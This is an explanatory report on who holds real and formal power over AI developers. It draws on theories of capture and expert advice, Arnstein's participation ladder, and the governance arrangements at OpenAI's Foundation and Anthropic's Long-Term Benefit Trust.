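# Influence and power in the bodies that oversee AI developers

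## The bodies that oversee AI developers, and what counts as influence

AI developers are companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their managers decide most of what the companies build and when they release it, but directors, trustees, outside experts, civil servants, engineers who write technical standards, and members of the public who answer consultations also have a say. A stakeholder body is any board, trust, panel, committee or consultation through which these people oversee a developer or advise on what it does. Some of these bodies have far more power than others, and the people who know most about a given model usually work for the company that built it.

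Two American examples show the range of influence over AI developers. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee, whose members all sit on the foundation's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, that committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A member of the public worried about the same model can write to a federal agency. When a US agency proposes a rule, it normally has to publish the text, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version, but it does not have to do what they ask. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They also summarise a study by Love of 854 federal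 rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court.

### Five kinds of body

Most bodies fall somewhere between that committee and that comment box. They differ in who picks their members, whether anyone has to obey them, and what they have a right to know.

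| Body | Who appoints the members | Does its word bind? | What information it is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board or trust | Shareholders, a controlling nonprofit, or the sitting trustees | Yes, within the company | Company records for directors; whatever the contract grants for trustees |
| Panel that a company appoints | The company | Only where the company has promised to comply | Whatever the company chooses to share |
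| Panel that a government appoints | Officials | Usually not | Often only what officials agree to obtain |
| Standards committee | National standards bodies send delegates, or companies join as members | Not directly, but the law may reward compliance | Committee drafts; nothing about a developer's models |
| Open consultation | Nobody; anyone may take part | No, though officials may have to consider the replies | The published proposal |

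In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, whose votes bind the managers. The OpenAI Foundation instead appoints OpenAI's directors, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of Anthropic's. The trustees are further removed from the company than directors are, so they depend on a contract for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees may request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, and that the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer data.

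A company that sets up its own advisory panel writes the terms, picks the members, chooses the questions and can usually close the panel down. A few companies have given such a panel some binding power. When Meta created its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, it promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts but to treat the board's wider recommendations as advice.

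The European Union has the most elaborate government-appointed panel. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, named 60 experts to a Scientific Panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They advise the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a developer while they serve. It also allows them to send the AI Office a formal alert if a majority, 31 of the 60, believe that a model poses a serious risk. The AI Office then decides whether to act or close the matter.

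The panel cannot easily get information from developers. To request it, the member in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel, must show that the task is impossible without the information, and must ask for no more than the task requires. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and can refuse it. If the Office agrees, the European Commission asks the developer, and only the member in charge and that member's assigned contributors see the reply. A second EU body, the Advisory Forum, brings in industry, academia and civil society; the Commission describes it as a general advisory body.

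Standards committees write technical specifications, for example on how to test a system or document its risks. Europe has three official standards organisations. In CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies send the delegates, while companies can join the third, ETSI, directly. Following a standard is voluntary, but under the AI Act a company that follows one the Commission has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A committee of volunteers can therefore end up settling what a legal duty means in practice. All three organisations also hold permanent seats on the Advisory Forum, as does the EU's fundamental-rights agency, FRA (FRA, 2026).

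Open consultations have no members. Anyone may write in, and everyone works from the same published text. Some processes mix the types. One example is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code for developers of general-purpose AI.

### Access, influence and authority

Access means being given a seat, a meeting, a document, or a chance to speak. A tenant who gets three minutes at the microphone during a council meeting has access. Influence means changing a decision from what it would otherwise have been. If the councillors had already agreed to repair the tenant's street, a tenant who uses those three minutes to ask for the repair has not influenced the decision.

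Outsiders can often count instances of access, but they cannot see influence. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese points out that lobbying is observable, while identifying influence requires an estimate of what regulators would have done without it. For example, the European Commission reports that the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The meeting shows a high level of access, but finding out whether it influenced the AI Office would require knowing what the office would have done that autumn without it.

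Formal authority is the legal right to make or block a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. A car owner has formal authority over repairs, because the garage needs the owner's approval to replace the gearbox. The mechanic who has inspected the car has much of the real authority, because the owner nearly always agrees. A committee that looks powerful may likewise have little real authority. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told Fortune (2025) that it can "request delays" of releases. That phrase is milder than a right to halt them, and the wording alone does not show which is closer to daily practice.

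In AI oversight, a knowledge asymmetry is the gap between what a developer knows about its systems and what its overseers know. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a similar gap in Providence, Rhode Island, where elected residents were discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The city proposed four for the white district and two for the black one, and several black representatives objected. A city official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot and available property, which most of the residents did not understand. Federal observers could see that the available money would have paid for a fairer split, but the residents endorsed the city's plan. Arnstein blames the official's prestige and the residents' sense of futility as well as the jargon.

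### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, wrote the article to separate participation that shares power from participation that only appears to. She wrote about poor residents in federal programmes such as Model Cities, which paid cities to plan the renewal of run-down districts. She sorted what officials offered these residents into eight rungs, by how much power it gave them over the result.

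On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials use committees and meetings to win residents over or correct their supposed failings, which Arnstein calls non-participation. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls tokenism. Officials inform people, ask their opinion or give them advisory seats, but keep the decision for themselves. Residents begin to gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With delegated power, residents hold a majority of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme.

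In Arnstein's examples of the upper rungs, residents got money as well as seats. In Philadelphia the residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, the right to review any plan before it reached the city council, and a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven got eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents could hire and fire their own technicians, which is also the obvious remedy for what happened in Providence. She was also wary of the word "access", because the housing department had required only that citizens have access to the decision-making process, and many mayors took this as permission to keep them in an advisory role.

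On this scale the US comment process is consultation. The EU's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum are placation, because their members advise and officials decide. Delays can make an advisory seat less useful. ECNL, a non-profit with a seat on the forum, complains in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) that the selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the forum had no part in key consultations in the first half of 2026. On paper, OpenAI's committee would sit near the top of the ladder because it has the right to halt releases. But its members are directors of the foundation whom no community elects, and Arnstein cared a good deal about whether representatives had a constituency to answer to.

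She acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs, that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc, and that the ladder leaves out obstacles to gaining power, such as a poor community's lack of knowledge. The last omission matters most for AI. The ladder ranks formal authority, but the Providence residents could have held every vote and still approved the same plan if nobody on their side could check the cost estimates.

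### Capture, and why it is hard to prove

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads oversight to serve that industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, thought capture was the normal condition of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, quotes him and argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI regulation especially prone to capture.

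The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation must move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must intend this and act to bring it about. By this test, a restaurant owner who befriends the hygiene inspector and persuades him, year after year, to overlook a broken freezer has captured him. An inspector who overlooks the freezer out of laziness has not been captured, even though the diners get just as ill. Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than having none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced it. Capture alone is therefore a poor reason to abolish an overseer.

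Information capture, a variety that bears directly on AI, is control that a party gains by supplying so much technical material that participants with fewer resources cannot keep up, as when a large law firm sends a small opponent forty boxes of documents a week before trial. Tran and colleagues looked for it in 2,664 of the longer comments that agencies received on AI and found little sign that comments alone produce it. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers removed the reports attached to the comments, and information capture is supposed to work through bulk. They also did not trace the comments' effect on the rules.

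Capture is much harder to establish in a given case. Say that a developer asks officials to drop a testing requirement from a draft, and the final text omits it. Officials who would otherwise have kept the requirement may have given way because the developer had meetings with them and the only engineers in the room. Such pressure could amount to capture. Or the developer may have been right that the test did not measure what officials thought it measured, as a disinterested expert would have told them. If that advice persuaded them, it was also influence, but the public gains from it. Or the officials may already have agreed, perhaps because their minister wanted lighter rules, and would have cut the clause anyway, in which case the developer did not influence them.

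All three stories leave the same evidence, a final text that matches the developer's request. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter in the same book, complains that generations of research looked no further than such matches. The problem is worse when only the developer understands the test, because officials then cannot judge whether its objection is sound, and a researcher who reads the file years later probably cannot either.

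Carpenter and Moss observe that an 1892 letter scholars have long cited as evidence of regulatory capture shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. In the letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view.

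Even when an industry plainly gets its way, its influence can be hard to judge. Coglianese imagines firms that persuade a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of the tens of billions it had planned. The firms do better than they would have without lobbying, but worse than with no rule. If the original rule cost far more than it was worth, the public may not have lost from the change. Complaints from participants do not settle the matter. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that groups that failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured.

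### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study influence indirectly because nobody can observe what officials or directors would have decided without it. Each kind of evidence is suited to answering one question.

- **Theory:** when would knowing more give someone control over a decision that another person has the legal right to make?
- **Charters, contracts and statutes:** who may block a decision, and what must the developer tell them?
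- **Case histories:** what did a board or panel do when it came into conflict with the company?
- **Counts of seats, meetings and comments:** who got in?
- **Comparisons of drafts with submissions:** whose requests does the final text match?
- **Interviews and coded news coverage:** by what routes do participants and reporters think influence travels?
- **Experiments on groups:** does a group decide differently when one member knows more than the rest?
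- **Statistical studies of other regulated fields:** what changes when overseers gain seats, staff or money?

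## Theory: how knowing more becomes having power

A board can have the right to reject any proposal and still accept nearly all of them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) found that whether a sensible board does this depends mostly on who has learned what by the time it decides.

### Boards that approve what they cannot judge

The model has two parties, a superior who holds the formal authority and a subordinate who investigates and makes proposals. One of the economists' examples is a board of directors and its management. The two sides face several possible projects, and the board may also choose none. At first all the projects look alike. For each side at least one of them would turn out badly, so neither will pick blindly. Both sides try to find out what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability E and the managers with probability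 e, and whoever fails learns nothing. Each side chooses how hard to try, and trying harder is more burdensome.

If the board finds out, it picks its own favourite, whatever the managers propose. If only the managers find out, they propose their favourite and the board agrees, because the managers' choice benefits the board on average and a blind pick might do harm. If neither side finds out, nothing goes ahead. The managers therefore get their way with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the board does not know multiplied by the chance that the managers do.

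Suppose the managers nearly always know their own business, so that e is 0.9. If the board does little research and E is 0.2, the managers get their way with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the board does a lot and E is 0.6, the probability falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The board has the same legal powers in both cases. At a real developer, E would depend on factors such as whether the directors have their own technical staff, which test results they see, and how many days they get before a launch.

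Managers also have more real authority in the model when their superior is overloaded or short of time. A superior with too many subordinates learns less about each one, and a short deadline makes the superior's investigation cursory. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who first look at an annual report when it reaches their desks usually have no time to do anything but approve it. Having several superiors can raise or lower managers' authority. Superiors who share the benefits of checking may each leave the work to the others, while those who distrust one another may each check more carefully. Subordinates can also play their superiors off against each other.

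### When checking backfires

So far e has stayed fixed at 0.9, but managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate. They raise their effort until (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is their gain from getting their favourite project and g′(e) is the added burden of a little more effort. When E rises, the left side shrinks, so e falls.

The effect can be large. If the cost of effort grows with its square, e is proportional to 1 − E. Managers who reach e = 0.9 when E is 0.2 would reach only 0.45 when E is 0.6. The probability that they get their way would fall from 0.72 to 0.18, and the probability that nobody learns anything and nothing goes ahead would rise from 0.08 to 0.22.

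Whether the board gains from checking lightly depends on how far the managers share its aims. Suppose the board's favourite project is worth 1 to it, and the managers' favourite is worth 0.9 to it on average. Light checking then gives the board 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.85, while heavy checking gives it 0.76, even before subtracting the cost of checking. If the managers' favourite is worth only 0.5, light checking gives 0.56 and heavy checking 0.69. The two are equal when the managers' favourite is worth about 0.74. Aghion and Tirole even argue that an ideal organisation always overloads its superiors a little, because a boss with no time to interfere can credibly promise not to.

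The discouragement effect applies to open-ended work, such as devising a new safety method, where the managers' curiosity is worth protecting. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzling company money or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes people behave better. Finding out whether a developer ran the safety tests it promised to run is monitoring, so the effect is not a general argument against auditing developers.

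The board's willingness to approve proposals also rests on the assumption that an uninformed board would rather have the managers' favourite project than none, which may not be true for AI. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole change this assumption by adding a project that would harm the board. If the managers can prove what the projects are worth, an uninformed board can then withhold approval until they have ruled out the harmful one. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving directors the power to halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. Directors who understand little about a model can still refuse to release it until they are shown evidence they can check, rather than just the managers' word that it is safe.

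A veto can also discourage managers from sharing information that its holder needs. Suppose the managers know something early on that would help the board investigate. If the board can overrule them, they gain from sharing it only when the fraction of their benefit that they would keep under the board's favourite project is larger than e. If e is 0.9, the board's choice must give them more than 90% of the benefit they would get from their own. In the basic model, managers whom the board cannot overrule always gain from sharing, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this holds in every extension of the model. So when interests conflict, managers may tell an advisory body more than they would tell one with a veto.

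### What an interested expert can credibly say

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers are either informed or uninformed, and the board accepts or rejects their proposal. Real experts can also slant what they report. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who knows the truth, wants a somewhat different decision than the decision-maker does, and can say anything without penalty.

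In a simple example, an official must decide how widely a developer may release a model, on a scale from 0 (keep it in the laboratory) to 1 (release it to everyone without restrictions). The official wants to choose the point that is best for the public, but considers every point equally likely to be the best. The developer knows which point is best and always wants a release 0.1 wider. The official knows both of these things about the developer, but cannot check what it says.

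The developer cannot credibly report the exact number. If the official took reports at face value, a developer that knew the right answer was 0.5 would say 0.6. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would learn to add more, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. The developer can credibly give only a coarse report, such as "below this point" or "above this point", with the dividing line placed so that the developer has no reason to lie.

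If the dividing line is a, an official who hears "below a" does best to choose the middle of that range, a/2, and one who hears "above a" does best to choose (1 + a)/2. When the truth is exactly a, the developer wants a + 0.1 and must be indifferent between the two choices, so a + 0.1 must lie halfway between them, at a/2 + 1/4. Solving a + 0.1 = a/2 + 1/4 gives a = 0.3.

The developer can credibly say either "below 0.3", in which case the official chooses 0.15, or "above 0.3", in which case the official chooses 0.65. The warning, "below 0.3", is much more precise than the reassurance, "above 0.3", which covers 70% of the scale. The official should therefore expect the developer's good news to be vague.

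A third message would not help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives the general formula. With N messages and a bias of b, the nth dividing line lies at n/N − 2n(N − n)b. With three messages and a bias of 0.1, the first line would fall at about −0.07, which is off the scale. With two messages, the line lies at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, nothing the developer says can be believable.

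One way to measure what the official still does not know is the variance, the average squared distance between the truth and the official's best guess. With no advice, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, the range below 0.3 comes up 30% of the time and has a variance of 0.3²/12, while the range above it comes up 70% of the time and has a variance of 0.7²/12. The average of the two, weighted by how often each range comes up, is about 0.031.

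| Developer's bias | Most that it can credibly say | Variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number | 0 |
| 0.025 | One of four ranges, divided at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | One of two ranges, divided at 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |

These are best cases. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on the model, Dean (2017) points out that the expert may also babble while the listener pays no attention. This outcome is always possible because neither has any reason to change while the other carries on. The words themselves are arbitrary, and Dean suggests that the names of football teams would do, as long as both sides know which range each one stands for.

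Vagueness hurts the developer as well. Its average loss, again measured in squared distance but from its own preferred point, is 0.031 plus 0.01 for the bias. If it could commit to reporting the truth, it would lose only the 0.01. A developer with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders test its models, provided it commits before it knows what they will find. Afterwards, a developer with bad results would rather keep quiet.

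The model assumes that the official knows the size of the bias, which people dispute in practice. It also makes the generous assumption that the expert knows everything, although making experts more competent does not guarantee better advice. *Advice and Competence* (Hafer and Landa, 2025) finds that, in a wide class of situations, a leader may expect worse advice from a more competent adviser.

### Capture by organisation, by volume and by free help

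The two models above explain power by who knows what, while the best-known theory of capture relies much more on who is organised. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler started from the observation that the state has a power to coerce that no citizen shares, and asked which industries would manage to use it for their own benefit. He listed four things they would want: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complements, and fixed prices.

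Barriers to competitors are often better for an industry than cash, because newcomers can join the industry and claim a share of a subsidy. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year, while half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He also noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938.

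Consumers put up with such measures because each of them loses little, and finding out about every measure and voting on it takes time and effort. The industry has a lot at stake and is easier to organise because it has few members. ProMarket (2021), a website on competition and regulation, describes the producers as a compact, well-informed group and the consumers as neither compact nor well informed.

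Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks competed less on long hauls) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half the variation between the 48 states in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, though for six-wheel trucks the effect of road quality was too weak to tell from chance. He conceded that good roads might be a result of trucking as well as a cause of it. The railways' influence was clear enough in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

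Railways did not need to know more about engineering than legislators did to get a rule like that. If Stigler is right, developers could dominate AI oversight even if every official understood the technology perfectly.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, criticises Congress and the courts for never making anyone filter the information that goes into the American regulatory process, which leaves participants better off sending too much than too little. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that some of the legal doctrines responsible were meant to keep agencies' decisions in the open. Howard Learner, a lawyer who runs a public-interest environmental group and so might expect to be disadvantaged, called the arguments strong and provocative in a published response (Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure,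 and Information Capture*).

Flooding an overseer with documents lowers its chance of becoming informed (E in Aghion and Tirole's model) without changing its formal authority. Companies can also hand over only the evidence that suits them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel counts both as information capture and argues that AI regulators are exposed to it because the companies they regulate hold nearly all the relevant expertise.

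Lobbying may also work without changing anybody's mind. In 2006 the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly subsidise legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about many more issues than they have time to work on. By supplying research, political intelligence and help with drafting, a lobbyist makes it easier for a friendly legislator to work on one issue, so more gets done on it.

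The idea complicates the case of officials who already wanted to drop a testing requirement when a developer asked them to. Perhaps they had no time to write a replacement, and the requirement would have stayed in the text if the developer had not sent one. In that case the developer would have had influence without persuading anyone.

### The case for listening to the industry

A developer's advice is worth having even when it is biased. In the example above, an official who refuses to hear a developer with a bias of 0.1 is left with a variance of 0.083 instead of 0.031. The refusal gives up nearly two-thirds of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring.

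On these assumptions, the official does better to hand the whole decision to a mildly biased developer than to keep it and listen to the developer's advice. Every release would then be 0.1 too wide, for an average squared error of 0.01, about a third of the error when the official keeps the decision and listens. Ignoring the developer and choosing 0.5 every time is better than handing over the decision only when the bias is above about 0.29.

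The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a release 0.1 too wide is exactly as bad as one 0.1 too narrow. If releases that are too wide can do irreversible damage, and third parties bear most of it, then squared distance understates how bad it is to always err on that side.

Von Knebel argues that some risks may be visible only to people close to the development of the newest models, so a regulator that keeps its distance from the industry could miss them. The brief recommends that governments build their own expertise and still talk to companies, under rules that limit favouritism.

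A second expert can help keep the first honest, but this depends on which way the two are biased. Krishna and Morgan modeled an official who hears from two perfectly informed experts in turn. When both experts want a higher number than the official does, adding the second never helps and can make the outcome worse. Consulting only an expert with a bias of 1/40 leaves a variance of 0.0083. Adding an expert with a bias of 1/9 raises the variance to at least 0.0247 if both influence the decision, because the less biased expert also becomes vaguer.

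When the experts lean in opposite directions, the official gains from hearing both unless both are extremists. Suppose a campaigner who wants narrower releases speaks first, and a developer with a bias of 0.1 speaks second. The official follows the campaigner's number unless the developer objects and names one at least 0.2 higher. If the truth is 0.5 and the campaigner says so, the developer would like 0.6 but can only get 0.7 or more by objecting, which is no better for it than 0.5. If the campaigner instead says 0.45, the developer objects, says 0.65 and gets it, which is worse for the campaigner than the 0.5 it would have got by telling the truth. This works for every true value up to 0.8, above which a credible objection would have to go past the top of the scale. The remaining variance is below 0.001.

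The strength of the campaigner's bias does not matter, but who speaks last does. If an extremist speaks last, the official may learn nothing. Two extremists, each with a bias of 0.5 or more, reveal nothing whichever speaks first. Krishna and Morgan compare them to the guests on a political talk show. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal the whole truth.

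All this requires the campaigner to know as much as the developer. A campaigner who has never seen the test results cannot tell whether 0.5 is right, so the developer has no well-founded figure to object to. A civil-society seat on an advisory panel could therefore give its holder a great deal of influence or almost none, depending on what the holder is allowed to read.

Stigler's theory has also become somewhat less persuasive since 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, which made the phrase famous. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. The law professor Richard Epstein argues in ProMarket's collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) that interest-group politics still thrives but that industry often comes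 second.

The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can protect the public and favour large firms at the same time. Proving that new drugs are safe and effective, as regulators require, is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010 made small banks leave the market. This can happen without firms capturing their regulator, so a safety rule that suits the biggest AI developers is weak evidence that they wrote it.

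### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories disagree about enough to be worth checking against what happens in practice.

- Extra seats, votes or vetoes should change few decisions unless the overseers also get staff, time or information. If bodies that gained votes and nothing else began to win arguments with managers, Aghion and Tirole's model would be in trouble.
- Managers should get their way more often when a decision is rushed, or when the people checking it have many others to deal with.
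- Where interests clash, developers should volunteer more to bodies that can only advise than to bodies that can block them.
- Advisers who all lean the same way should do no better than the most moderate of them would alone, while an equally well-informed opponent should help a lot. Researchers can test this in the laboratory, with volunteers playing the experts.
- Lobbyists should spend most of their time with officials who already agree with them if Hall and Deardorff are right, and with waverers if lobbying is mainly persuasion. Interviews with people who lobby on AI can help here.
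- If Stigler is right, the rules that the industry wants most should make life harder for new competitors.

Counting vetoes is a poor way to test this theory. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates do not propose projects they expect their superiors to reject. A committee that has never blocked a release may approve whatever managers propose, or managers may fix every problem before the meeting because they expect the committee to object.

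The most useful test of whether developers' influence comes from knowing more would be to give an overseer good technical staff and direct access to a developer's models, while changing nothing else. If the influence comes from knowledge, it should shrink. If it comes from money, organisation and the public's indifference, it should hardly change, and the new staff will mainly describe the overseer's decisions with better information, without changing the outcomes.

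## What company charters and contracts say about who decides

A board with every legal power can still lose real authority to managers who know more. It therefore matters who is entitled to information under a company's legal documents, as well as who has the votes. The rights to look for in these documents are the rights to appoint the people who decide, to remove them, to block a decision, and to be informed.

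OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis explains the idea with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company's advisers thought it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors other than the price.

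The form allows directors to consider the public but gives the public no power over them. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Both companies have therefore added other arrangements.

### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company first proposed a restructuring that would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are all of humanity. She reviewed the plan for over a year in coordination with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit, now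 the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for written commitments.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders may have some power to remove them too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its mission, to sell material assets or, with some exceptions, to create new stock with voting rights on directors.

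The Safety and Security Committee can block the company in two ways. It can halt a release, and the company and the Foundation must also sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The difference could matter if the committee is too busy to act, because a launch that needs its approval would stop, while one it can only halt would go ahead. The word "effective" makes it hard to tell whether the contract is closer to requiring approval or to giving the committee a power to halt.

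On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations. But the memorandum does not define a safety issue. Giving a safety team less computing power, or moving a launch forward by a month, could count as a safety issue or as ordinary business. A director who favours a quick release can also cite the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and argue that delaying a model that might speed up medical research would harm humanity.

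The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and anything more they get about safety. If managers tell the directors little, he may also know little.

The Foundation has a broader right. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the Foundation used this clause to have its own people test models, it could do more to close the knowledge asymmetry than extra votes would.

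California's attorney general also gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Model releases do not require this notice. The office may hire experts to study any of these changes at the Foundation's expense, much as the Philadelphia residents Arnstein described had planners paid for by someone else.

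To change the committee's authority, the Foundation only has to give the attorney general advance notice. But OpenAI also promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A San Francisco court would have to decide how much the committee's power could be weakened without breaking that promise.

### Two boards with nine directors in common

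Most of the directors on the company's board also sit on the Foundation's. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements, counts "two out of 11" Foundation directors who are not also on the company's board. These are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was also one of Anthropic's original trustees. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director.

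If the Foundation's board voted on removing one of the nine shared directors, and that director abstained, eight of the ten remaining voters would be the director's colleagues on the company's board. The scorecard concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also lists personal conflicts of interest, including more than $2 billion in stakes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, holds in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

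The overlap between the boards has some advantage. A Foundation director who attends the company's board meetings sees the budgets, the launch plans and the arguments about them, which a director who sits only on the Foundation's board would have to ask about. Jennings thought the commitments as a whole would keep the nonprofit's safety mission first across OpenAI.

The safeguards against divided loyalty are fairly weak, though. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board judges who is. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each, and the company's chief compliance officer provides it with outside lawyers. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions is a stronger safeguard, but it's hard to check what directors actually considered.

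### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026. The company's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock. The public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

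| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders personally | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a single share | Electing and removing the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company that the seven founders own, which has a single share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors |
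| E | Employees other than the founders | A short list of special matters |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial stake. The trust's five trustees vote their share as a unit. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their successors for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before each election (Morley and colleagues). Current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and, since October 2026, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

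Anthropic's trustees cannot fire anyone who works at the company. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and added that it would still be true once the trust had chosen most of the board. To replace the chief executive, the trust would have to elect directors willing to do so.

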